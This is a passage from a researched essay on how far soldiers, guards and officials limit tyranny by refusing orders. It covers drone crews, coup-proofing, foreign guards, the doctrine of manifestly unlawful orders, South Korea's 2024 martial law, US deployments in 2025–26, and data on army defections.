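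Evasion is hard to count because it leaves few records when it succeeds, and people may invent or exaggerate it once a regime has fallen and prosecutors are asking questions. Careless work can also look like resistance. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings of Milgram's sessions and found that fully obedient volunteers broke the experiment's rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who eventually quit, measured while they were still complying. The most common violation among the obedient was reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made a wrong answer and another shock almost certain (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*).

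Secrecy also limits what quiet refusal can achieve. In May 1989, seven senior commanders signed a petition asking the leadership to withdraw the troops. A colonel dictated the text and names over the telephone to a party researcher, whose friends made copies. Nobody could tell where the petition came from or whether it was genuine, so it had less influence, including on officers who might have joined if they had been sure.

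### Killing by remote control

Drone crews are the nearest existing equivalent to remote-controlled police. American crews have killed people in Afghanistan and elsewhere from bases in the United States. They are thousands of miles from their targets, but may watch a person for days before a strike and see the bodies afterwards.

Some drone operators find their work distressing. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators and found clinically significant symptoms in 4.3 per cent. Studies of troops returning from deployment have commonly found rates of 10 to 18 per cent. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of American drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft, and found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses after adjusting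 for factors such as age and time in service. Both studies probably miss some distress, because a pilot who reports a psychological problem may lose permission to fly.

Killing from a distance can still distress the people who do it, but distress is poor evidence that they would refuse. Many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed while visibly upset, and Trapp wept but still passed on his orders. Neither study of the crews measured how often they declined to fire. The crews' targets were also supposed to be armed enemies abroad, so the studies don't show how an operator would respond to an order to shoot protesters in his own city.

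Remote operators nevertheless work in conditions that favour obedience. Unlike a soldier in the street, who is close to the crowd and may be far from his commander, an operator may have a supervisor in the room and see the crowd on a screen. Doliński and Grzyb found the most obedience in a similar arrangement. The work can also be split between people who find a target, people who approve the strike and people who fire, so that each does only part of the killing.

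Quiet refusal would become harder as well. Some policemen in Battalion 101 disobeyed standing orders and spared people when nobody was monitoring them. A drone's camera and control system can record where the operator aimed and how long he hesitated. A supervisor could then hand the controls to someone else at once, whereas China's leaders needed a night to remove Xu.

Leaking is the main exception, since remote operations produce recordings and documents that staff can copy. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst who had helped locate targets for drone strikes in Afghanistan, gave classified documents about the drone programme to a journalist. He leaked them too late to stop the strikes the documents described, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

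Remote control therefore probably weakens the enforcer check well before autonomy removes the operator, although nobody has tested how soldiers and remote operators respond to the same order. Remote control could still save some lives, because an operator who is in no danger has less reason to panic than the soldiers who fired on the crowds in Beijing. There might be fewer killings that nobody ordered, even if orders to kill became easier to carry out.

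## How rulers secure their guards: divided forces, pay and foreign troops

Rulers who doubt that ordinary soldiers will shoot can build an elite guard from people they trust more. But a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, used the guard to hold President Mohamed Bazoum captive and took his place.

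### The price of loyalty

In a simple model, a guard of strength s could seize power with probability c(s), which rises as the guard gets stronger, and holding power is worth R. Attempting a coup is therefore worth c(s)R to the guard on average, so the ruler must offer at least that much to keep it loyal.

Suppose that holding power is worth $1 billion and that a ruler who expects an uprising is choosing between two guards.

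| | Small guard | Large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that it could seize power, c(s) | 5% | 30% |
| Price of its loyalty, c(s)R | $50 million | $300 million |
| Ruler's chance of surviving the uprising | 60% | 80% |
| Expected value to the ruler after paying the guard | $550 million | $500 million |

The large guard's extra protection is worth $200 million to the ruler, but keeping it loyal costs $250 million more. He is therefore better off with the small guard, even though it leaves him twice as likely to fall.

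A ruler can pay smaller bribes if plotters are punished when they fail. If prison or execution is as bad for them as losing $100 million, a coup by the large guard is worth 0.3 × $1 billion − 0.7 × $100 million, or $230 million. For the small guard the same calculation gives a negative value, so it would stay loyal without a bribe. A ruler can save money by making coups harder or more dangerous to attempt.

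The model treats the guard as one person, but real plotters have to persuade each other first. The guards also have to believe the ruler's offer. Once the uprising is over, the ruler has a reason to cut their pay, and guards who expect this may move against him before he can.

### Why a dangerous enemy can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual account leaves out what happens after a coup, when the new rulers still have to fight the enemy that made the old ruler build a strong army. Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion, and within weeks the rebels had taken the main northern towns.

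Suppose that ruling the country would be worth 100 to a general and that his present position is worth 25. A coup would succeed four times in five, and he would lose 30 by attempting one, whatever the result. With no enemy, a coup is worth 80 − 30 = 50, so he attempts it. If there is an enemy that the army would beat only half the time, and the general loses everything if the enemy wins, staying loyal is worth 12.5 and a coup is worth 40 − 30 = 10, so he stays loyal.

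Let p be the chance that a general's coup succeeds, q the chance of beating the enemy, b the value of the general's present position and k the loss he takes by attempting a coup. Both b and k are fractions of the value of ruling. The general stays loyal if q(p − b) ≤ k. A more dangerous enemy lowers q, so the ruler can safely give the army more weapons.

A ruler who knows how dangerous the enemy is can always find a level of funding that keeps the general loyal, although the army may then be too weak to win. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute coups to disagreement about how dangerous the enemy is. If the ruler overestimates the threat, he creates a powerful army whose general knows that the enemy would pose little danger after a coup. If he underestimates the threat, the army stays loyal but may lose the war.

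They also dispute the common view that dictators prefer incompetent officers. In their model, a ruler does better to hire a good general and give him fewer weapons than to hire a bad one who will waste them. To test this, they looked at 27 members of Iraq's high command from the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War, when Saddam Hussein had learned which of his officers could fight. By 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same post and eight had been promoted. Two had died, two had retired, and the fate of four was unknown. Saddam evidently did not purge his best commanders once the danger had passed, but the evidence covers only one ruler over a few years.

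The assumption that the general loses everything if the enemy wins is reasonable for a foreign invasion but much less so for a popular uprising. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Such an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by letting the protesters win. A dangerous enemy abroad may therefore make an army more loyal, while a large movement at home may make it less loyal.

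### The tools of coup-proofing

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to stop the security forces from overthrowing him. Syria was once one of the most coup-prone countries in the world. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power in the last of them and ruled until he died in 2000. The paper examines how Assad, Saddam and the Saudi royal family made themselves much harder to remove.

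All three regimes built a second army outside the regular chain of command. It only had to be strong enough to fight disloyal troops near the capital, not to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and placed National Guard garrisons between the army and Riyadh. The National Guard recruits from tribes that sided with the royal family during a revolt in 1929.

A second army can also turn on the ruler, so some rulers add a third. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary Republican Guard. In Syria, Assad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, the largest force in Damascus. When Assad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. He brought other elite units into the capital, and the two sides confronted each other for weeks until the brothers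 met and Rifaat backed down. Assad later shrank the Defense Companies and cut their pay to the regular army's level.

Assad trusted his brother because they were family, and Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials. Relatives share in the regime's privileges, but a close relative is also a plausible successor. Rulers can recruit more guards from an ethnic or religious group, whose members may fear what would happen to them under a different government.

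The group may be too small, however. Assad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, they would number 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but the conflict in Northern Ireland required as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000.

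A minority favoured in military recruitment can also end up taking power itself. French colonial administrators recruited Syria's officers largely from Alawites, Druze, Kurds and other minorities. After independence, factions of these officers fought for control through a series of coups, and by 1970 Alawites held nearly all the important positions.

Informers make plotting more dangerous. In 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the government, and the regime responded by creating several agencies that spied on the army and on each other. One of them had 5,000 staff, enough to place agents in every military formation. The more people a coup needs, the more likely one of them is an informer. Quinlivan thinks professional training helps rulers because skilled officers conclude that they need more troops to defeat the guard, and so have to approach more people.

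Rulers also rotate officers before they can build a personal following. Saddam used Baath Party files on members' tribal ties to decide whom to put in key posts and whom to sideline. Frequent moves make it harder for officers to plot together, but also give them less chance to learn to fight together.

Oil states can pay their guards most easily because they don't have to tax the public to do it. Syria had less money, so it let security officials profit from import licences and smuggling, income they could expect to lose if the regime fell. Shared guilt can bind guards even more tightly, because guards who expect to be killed if the regime falls will not change sides for a slightly better offer. During the Kurdish revolt of 1991, rebels captured an Iraqi prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards. According to a journalist whom Quinlivan quotes, none of the defenders survived.

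### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

Quinlivan chose regimes that had lasted, so their survival does not prove that coup-proofing works. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied rival forces across many countries in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year.

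De Bruin also used 16 case studies to find out why the coups failed. The main effect of rival forces was to give some soldiers a reason to resist, though they might also have made it harder for plotters to coordinate, according to a summary from Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect to lose their privileges under a new ruler. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that rival forces can provoke coups by breeding resentment in the regular army.

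Soldiers who resist a coup may also start a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, reports that an armed rival to the military increases the risk that a coup attempt will lead to civil war, although coup attempts are not especially likely to do so.

Researchers disagree about how much coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which it reduced the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer but that even long-serving rulers faced a high risk of one. The effect is hard to measure partly because rulers are most likely to create a new force when they already expect a coup. Some of the attempts that followed might have happened anyway, so De Bruin's result for the first year may overstate the harm.

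### The cost in war

Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to new brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two divisions in reserve, so the divisions that opened its offensive did not have them. The T-62s went into battle later, in desperate attempts to break through. On the third day, the guard seems to have lost many of its tanks when it attacked with two battalions in a battle involving whole divisions.

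Separate chains of command can also leave senior officers unaware of major operations. Iraq's chief of staff later said the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

It is hard to say how much coup-proofing contributed to these countries' defeats, because Israel might have beaten Syria wherever Syria had stationed its new tanks. Quinlivan notes that elite guards can fight well as individual units, since they have better weapons and more experienced soldiers. But their skill is of little use if the ruler won't send them to the front. Powell similarly expects coup-proofing to encourage rebellion mainly when the ruler is too afraid of a coup to let his guards leave the capital.

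A ruler may still think the bargain worthwhile. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, soldiers from the regular army joined an uprising in the south. Saddam had kept loyal units in and around Baghdad throughout the war. The capital stayed quiet, and his forces crushed the revolt.

Assad's son Bashar inherited a heavily coup-proofed army and never fell to a coup. But his father's methods had given the soldiers little reason to risk their lives for him, and in late 2024 most of them stopped fighting. Rebels reached Damascus in less than two weeks.

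### Guards from outside

Foreign soldiers are the closest historical equivalent to an enforcer with no ties to the population. They have no neighbours in the crowds they police, may not speak the local language, and often have nowhere to go if the ruler falls. Machiavelli still warned princes against mercenary captains, because a capable one would pursue his own greatness and an incapable one would lose the war.

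King Louis XVI of France had reason to prefer foreign guards. In July 1789, soldiers of the French Guards, many of whom lived among the people of Paris, helped a crowd take the Bastille. When insurgents attacked the Tuileries Palace on 10 August 1792, many of the French national guardsmen defending it changed sides. About 900 Swiss Guards stayed and opened fire, but they were far too few to save the monarchy. Louis, who had already taken refuge with the legislature, sent them an order to stop, and some 600 of them died in the fighting and the massacres that followed. Swiss troops were not always loyal, however. In 1790 a Swiss regiment at Nancy had joined two French regiments in a mutiny over pay.

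The mamluks of Egypt, the slave soldiers in Hume's example, had much more power. Most were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whom a ruler bought as boys and trained to depend on him. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large corps of them in the 1240s. He died in 1249, during an invasion by French crusaders, and his mamluks helped defeat the invaders and capture their king. In May 1250, about a month after that victory, they murdered his son and successor, Turanshah. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. The timing of the murder fits McMahon and Slantchev's theory, since the enemy had just stopped being a threat. But Turanshah had also begun to favour his own followers over his father's mamluks, which may be enough to explain the murder.

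Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as an infantry corps, the Janissaries. The early Janissaries could not marry while they served, so they had no children whose interests might compete with the sultan's. By the seventeenth century many had married, enrolled their sons and gone into business in Constantinople. In 1622 they overthrew and killed Osman II, who was reportedly planning to replace them. In 1807 they helped to depose Selim III, who had created a rival army modelled on European ones. These revolts resemble the backlash that De Bruin found in modern data. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, after securing the loyalty of the artillery.

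Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority. The government largely kept Shia out of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. During the mass protests of February and March 2011, these forces fired on crowds and no large part of them defected. About 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police then arrived to support the government, and two days later Bahraini forces cleared the main protest camp. Foreign recruitment probably explains only part of the forces' loyalty, because Bahraini Sunnis in the ranks also had something to lose if the monarchy fell.

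By August 2026, General Tiani needed protection from his own army. Late on 28 August, soldiers took over an air base in Niamey, Niger's capital, and others fired near the presidential palace. State media put the number of mutineers in the hundreds, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Many had been fighting jihadists, who had killed large numbers of soldiers over the previous year. The presidential guard stayed loyal and held the palace, but the mutineers at the base outnumbered the guard.

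Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force with 200 to 300 people in Niger, then attacked the mutineers on the ground and from the air. *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (Asadu, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, the battle could have gone either way until the Russians joined in. In *Inside 24-hour mutiny* (Associated Press, 2026), Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a think tank, said that all-out repression is easier with a foreign force. But the Russians had their own reasons to fight, because their headquarters was in the same airport complex as the base. They were also fighting armed soldiers, so the episode is weak evidence about whether they would shoot unarmed protesters.

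Tiani survived but became more dependent on Russia. A researcher quoted in AFP's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) expected the junta to put its own protection ahead of the war against the jihadists. This could lead to more deaths at the front, and such deaths seem to have provoked the mutiny.

Outsiders have tended to stay loyal when the ruler could pay them and his defeat would have been theirs too. The Assyrian Christians whom Britain recruited to help control Iraq belonged to a minority that Iraqi troops massacred in 1933, soon after independence. The mamluks and Janissaries were able to overthrow rulers who threatened their position because they were among the strongest forces near the throne. The 900 Swiss in France were too few to govern the country, as are the 300 Russians in Niger, but Russia can still bargain with Tiani by threatening to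 withdraw its men.

### Who could take over a machine guard

A machine may want neither money nor power, so the ruler would not have to pay it c(s)R, but its weapons could still be used to seize the palace. If the machines obey reliably, the chance to seize power passes to whoever can give them orders or change whom they obey. That could be a commander, a few operators, the engineers who update the software or the company that built the machines.

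In the earlier example, the large guard's loyalty cost $300 million, or $60,000 for each of its 5,000 members. If ten operators controlled machines of the same strength, the ruler would have to pay them $30 million each. The total could also rise, because the operators could stage a coup by agreeing among themselves, without having to win over soldiers as a general does. If this raised their chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, their loyalty would cost $600 million.

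In return, the ruler could watch ten people much more closely than 5,000, and he could choose them all from his own family or tribe. Saddam's tribe made up only about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. By Quinlivan's method, it could have supplied about 0.14 men aged 20 to 39 for every 1,000 people. To match the 20 security personnel per 1,000 people in Northern Ireland, each man would have had to control machines that did the work of about 140 people. With such machines, a group far too small to police a country by itself could do so, though relatives might still want power for themselves, as Rifaat al-Assad did.

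Rival forces might protect a ruler less well if they were automated. In De Bruin's cases, rival forces defeated coups mainly because some soldiers chose to resist. If a ruler divided his machines between two teams of operators, one team would still have to decide to fight the other, and an engineer with access to both sets of machines might be able to stop that team from fighting.

A foreign manufacturer would be even harder to deter. A general who seizes power inherits his country's enemies, but a company abroad does not, and it could sell its services to the next ruler. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen because the general knows more than the ruler about the enemy. A manufacturer would know more than the ruler about how the machines work, including whether somebody could redirect them, so the ruler might not even know who could stage a coup.

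The public would get little protection from any of this. Operators who could overthrow the ruler might demand a fortune from him and still carry out his orders to attack protesters. If they did overthrow him, they would have the same machines and could use them against the public too.

A ruler could try to keep sole control of an automated guard. He would still need people to repair and update the machines, and anyone who stole his credentials could command them. If he fell ill, as Hafez al-Assad did in 1983, he would have to let somebody else take command. That person could then overthrow him, as Tiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Bazoum in July 2023.

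## Refusing unlawful orders in a democracy

Soldiers in a democracy have two duties that can conflict. They must obey the elected civilians who command them, even when they think a policy is foolish, and they must disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who misjudges an order can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for committing a crime by obeying a manifestly unlawful one.

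### The black flag test

On 29 October 1956, just before invading Egypt's Sinai Peninsula, Israel announced a curfew in its Arab villages. Many residents of Kafr Qasim were working in the fields and did not hear about it. Border policemen under army command shot them as they came home, killing 49 people, including women and children. The battalion commander, Major Shmuel Malinki, had told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors during the curfew and to make no exception for returning workers. Officers in several nearby villages had the same order but let people go home.

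A military court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that manifest illegality "must wave like a black flag over the given order" (translation from Al-Monitor, 2016). He held that a merely formal or obscure illegality was not enough, and that the order had to be one that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart" (quoted in Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*). The trial established this doctrine in Israeli military law, but the punishments were mild. Malinki was sentenced to 17 years, and he and all the others were free by early 1960.

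Under Halevy's test, soldiers should normally obey an order that is unlawful but not obviously so, and the superior who gave it is responsible. American military law similarly presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers disobey at their own risk unless the order is patently illegal.

East German border guards seemed to have a stronger defence than Malinki's men, because their country's law allowed them to shoot people to prevent escapes. After reunification, German courts tried them anyway. In *The shootings at the Berlin wall case*, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of two guards who had shot a 20-year-old man as he climbed the Wall in 1984. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in 1996 that a law that manifestly and intolerably violates human rights must give way to justice. But it also told the lower courts to explain how a particular guard,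 given his schooling and indoctrination, could have recognised that shooting was a crime.

One guard, known as K.-H. W., took his case to the European Court of Human Rights (2001). He was 20 when he helped shoot a man swimming to West Berlin. The judges upheld his conviction by fourteen votes to three, and ruled that even a private could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated human rights. On the same day they dismissed an appeal by Egon Krenz, who had approved the retreat in Leipzig in 1989. Krenz had been sentenced to six and a half years in prison for his part in the shoot-to-kill policy (Eggleston 2001), while most guards received suspended sentences.

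These trials took place only because East Germany had ceased to exist. A guard on duty in 1984 had good reason to expect praise for shooting and punishment for refusing.

The test also covers few of the orders that an aspiring autocrat needs. Soldiers can tell from the order itself that shooting unarmed farmers is illegal. But an order to close a road, guard a building or move to another city usually looks routine, and its legality may depend on facts and statutes that the soldiers have never seen.

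### Do civilians have a right to be wrong?

The American political scientist Peter Feaver argued in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong. Voters can punish a president for a disastrous war but cannot vote out a general, so if officers could veto every policy they thought harmful, their judgment would replace the voters'. Feaver did not extend this right to illegal orders, so the dispute is mainly about lawful orders that seem immoral or ruinous and orders whose legality is uncertain.

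In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), Andrew Milburn, a US Marine officer, argued that officers must sometimes refuse even a legal order if it would seriously harm the country or their own troops. He pointed out that they swear to defend the Constitution, not to obey the president. German law is closer to Milburn's view than American law is. German soldiers need not obey orders that violate human dignity. In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court sided with Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq.

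A principled refusal can turn into a coup, as happened in Honduras in 2009. That June, the army refused to distribute ballots for a poll on changing the constitution because the courts had ruled the poll illegal. President Manuel Zelaya dismissed the army's commander, but the Supreme Court reinstated him. Three days later, soldiers seized Zelaya at home and flew him to Costa Rica. The army said it was enforcing a court's arrest warrant, but its chief lawyer later admitted that expelling the president had broken the law. The army could have refused to handle the ballots and left Zelaya in office.

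Obedience can be just as dangerous. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the constitution, and the army carried out his orders. Feaver's argument is weak in such cases because it relies on voters being able to correct a leader's mistakes later. Refusal is easiest to defend when the ruler is attacking elections or the legislature and the soldiers let others decide who governs.

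### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, but several later testified that he simply informed them of his decision (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's work. But the constitution allowed a majority of the Assembly's 300 members to end martial law, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping members from voting.

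Police closed the Assembly's gates, let lawmakers through for about half an hour, and closed them again after the decree. Other lawmakers, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. The helicopters carrying special forces arrived late because Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, had repeatedly withheld permission to enter Seoul's airspace. When the soldiers broke in through windows, parliamentary staff blocked their way with furniture and sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

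Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he thought the order was illegal and did not have it carried out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order from his own commander, Lee Jin-woo, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

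Other units had orders to seize servers at the National Election Commission. Lawyers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected, and some of its officers waited at motorway rest stops or ate instant noodles in a shop instead of going in. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he declined to help find the politicians on an arrest list.

About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted the decree before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the lawmakers had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

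The court's finding and the soldiers' slow progress through the building both suggest that the reluctance was real, though officers who expected prosecution had reason to exaggerate it. Poor planning also contributed to the failure, since Yoon had told few people in advance and sent only a few hundred soldiers.

A Seoul court sentenced five former commanders in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence chief, received the longest term, 18 years, for offences that included trying to arrest politicians. Lee received 15 years and Kwak nine. Kwak was convicted even though he had refused to remove the lawmakers, because he had already sent troops to the Assembly. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection and has appealed.

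In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, partly for using the presidential security service to resist his arrest. His bodyguards had blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest him in early January 2025, but most stood aside during the second, twelve days later.

Most of these refusals worked by causing delay. The lawmakers needed only a couple of hours, so Kim and Cho did not have to defeat anyone or persuade the whole army. A remotely controlled force with a few loyal operators would have had fewer officers who could delay it, and it might have reached the chamber before the vote.

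### The United States, 2025 and 2026

Between June and October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered National Guard troops to Los Angeles, Washington, Portland, Chicago and Memphis. The largest of the contested deployments was to Los Angeles, where he sent 4,000 Guard members after protests against immigration raids. Guard members generally obeyed, although two in Illinois, both running for office, said publicly that they would refuse to deploy against their neighbours.

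Judges did more than soldiers to end the deployments. In December 2025, the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking the use of 300 Guard members in Chicago. Howe explains in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois* that the decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in the law Trump used. Trump said the phrase meant civilian law enforcement, but the majority thought it probably meant the full-time military. Three justices dissented. Neither side had raised this point until a law professor did so in a brief. Trump then announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

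The federal appeals court for the western states let the Los Angeles deployment go ahead in June 2025. In October 2026, months after the troops had left, it ruled that the deployment was probably illegal (Somin 2026). A Guard member who refused to go in the summer of 2025 would have been disobeying an order the court had allowed, and would have waited sixteen months for it to agree with him. The order was probably unlawful, but not manifestly so.

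On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a 90-second video addressed to current military and intelligence personnel. "You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. He described the law accurately, but the six did not mention how few orders are clearly illegal or name any order to refuse. Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

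Kelly was the only one of the six the Pentagon could discipline, because he is a military retiree and the military can recall its retirees to active duty, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* points out. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Kelly of counselling troops to disobey lawful operations, formally censured him, and began proceedings that could cut his retirement rank and pay. In February, federal prosecutors asked a grand jury to indict the six lawmakers, but it refused.

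Kelly had sued in January, and a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment a month later. Hegseth had relied on the principle that soldiers have weaker free-speech rights because the armed forces depend on obedience. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1974, when it upheld the prison sentence of an officer who had urged soldiers not to go to Vietnam. The judge replied in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that no court had ever extended the principle to retired soldiers.

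The government appealed, arguing that Kelly's later criticism of military operations showed which orders he had in mind. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* answers that he could not have been trying to stop the city deployments, because they had all begun before the video. That reply is incomplete because some troops were still on duty and could have refused further orders. At the hearing in May 2026, the appeals judges seemed to lean towards Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

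The best available evidence on what service members think is a survey of 818 active-duty troops that Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst conducted in June 2025, before the video. About four in five said they understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal orders, and only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The survey shows that the rule is widely known, but it is much weaker evidence of whether troops would recognise an illegal order or risk a court-martial by refusing it.

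### Prosecutors, election officials and civil servants

A government that wants to imprison its opponents or overturn an election also needs civilians to sign charges and certify results. These civilians can usually refuse without risking prison, but they are often easier to replace than an army.

In February 2025, Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned rather than drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Several colleagues in the Justice Department resigned too, but the department eventually found a lawyer to sign the request to dismiss the case. The judge dismissed it permanently, so that the administration could not control Adams by threatening to revive it.

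Replacing an official can also backfire. Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia, left under pressure in September 2025 after declining to charge some of Trump's opponents. His successor, Lindsey Halligan, quickly obtained an indictment of the former FBI director James Comey. Two months later a judge threw it out because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. Navy Secretary John Phelan also lost his job in 2026, reportedly after he refused Hegseth's instruction to punish Kelly despite the court's order.

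Election officials can refuse a demand more easily when they hold office independently of the person making it. In January 2021, Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's elected secretary of state, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger refused, and Trump had no power to dismiss him.

Trump could dismiss the leaders of the Justice Department, and the next day he considered replacing the acting attorney general with Jeffrey Clark, an official who was willing to send Georgia a letter saying that the department had found serious problems with the election. The department's other leaders told Trump that they would resign together if he did, and that many more officials would follow. He kept the acting attorney general, and the department never sent the letter.

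## How much refusal has actually limited tyranny

Refusal by soldiers and police limits tyranny only if it changes what a ruler can do. Some rulers have fallen even though their armies obeyed, and others have stayed in power after several senior officers refused orders.

### Forty confrontations

The most direct evidence comes from the Dictator's Endgame project, which covers forty confrontations between dictators and peaceful movements. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) extended an existing dataset of resistance campaigns to 2014. They found 79 mainly nonviolent movements since 1946 that had at least 1,000 people and wanted to remove a leader or regime. They dropped movements that had met little repression, because they assumed that a dictator calls in the army only after the police have failed. They also dropped cases in which the protests had not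 really threatened the regime. For the remaining forty, they recorded the army's first decision.

Adding up the outcomes in their list of cases gives these totals:

| Army's first response | Episodes | Leader gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |

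The article's text once mentions fourteen loyalty shifts, apparently because it is counting countries and South Korea had two.

The army's choice predicts whether a country moves to democracy better than it predicts whether the leader falls. Leaders were out of power within a year after 87 per cent of loyalty shifts and 63 per cent of crackdowns. With so few cases, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the army's choice made no difference. Transitions to democracy followed 80 per cent of loyalty shifts and 26 per cent of crackdowns, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in 400 times.

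The army's choice may not have caused the outcome, since officers may desert a ruler because he is already losing. When Czechoslovakia's army stayed in its barracks in 1989, communist governments in neighbouring countries were already collapsing, and the regime might have fallen whatever the generals did.

The data may also understate the influence of refusal in other ways. An army that first shoots and later refuses counts as repressive. Venezuela's armed forces cracked down in 1958, but then soldiers mutinied and the dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled. Iran's army fired on protesters in 1978 but declared itself neutral in February 1979, a few weeks after the shah had left, and the last government he had appointed collapsed. In other cases people outside the army withdrew their support. Politburo colleagues pushed out Poland's party leader, Władysław Gomułka, after the crackdown of 1970,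 and Thailand's king made military rulers step down in 1973 and 1992.

The sample also leaves out movements that the police defeated by themselves, where the ruler never had to find out whether the army would obey.

### Defections and the success of campaigns

Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, used a broader dataset of major violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. According to Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, they found that defections by the security forces made success forty-six times as likely. This makes sense as a ratio of odds, which is what the usual statistical method for such data produces. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because multiplying any chance above 2.2 per cent by 46 gives more than 100 per cent. A campaign with a 30 per cent chance of success has odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by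 46 gives about 20 to 1, or a 95 per cent chance.

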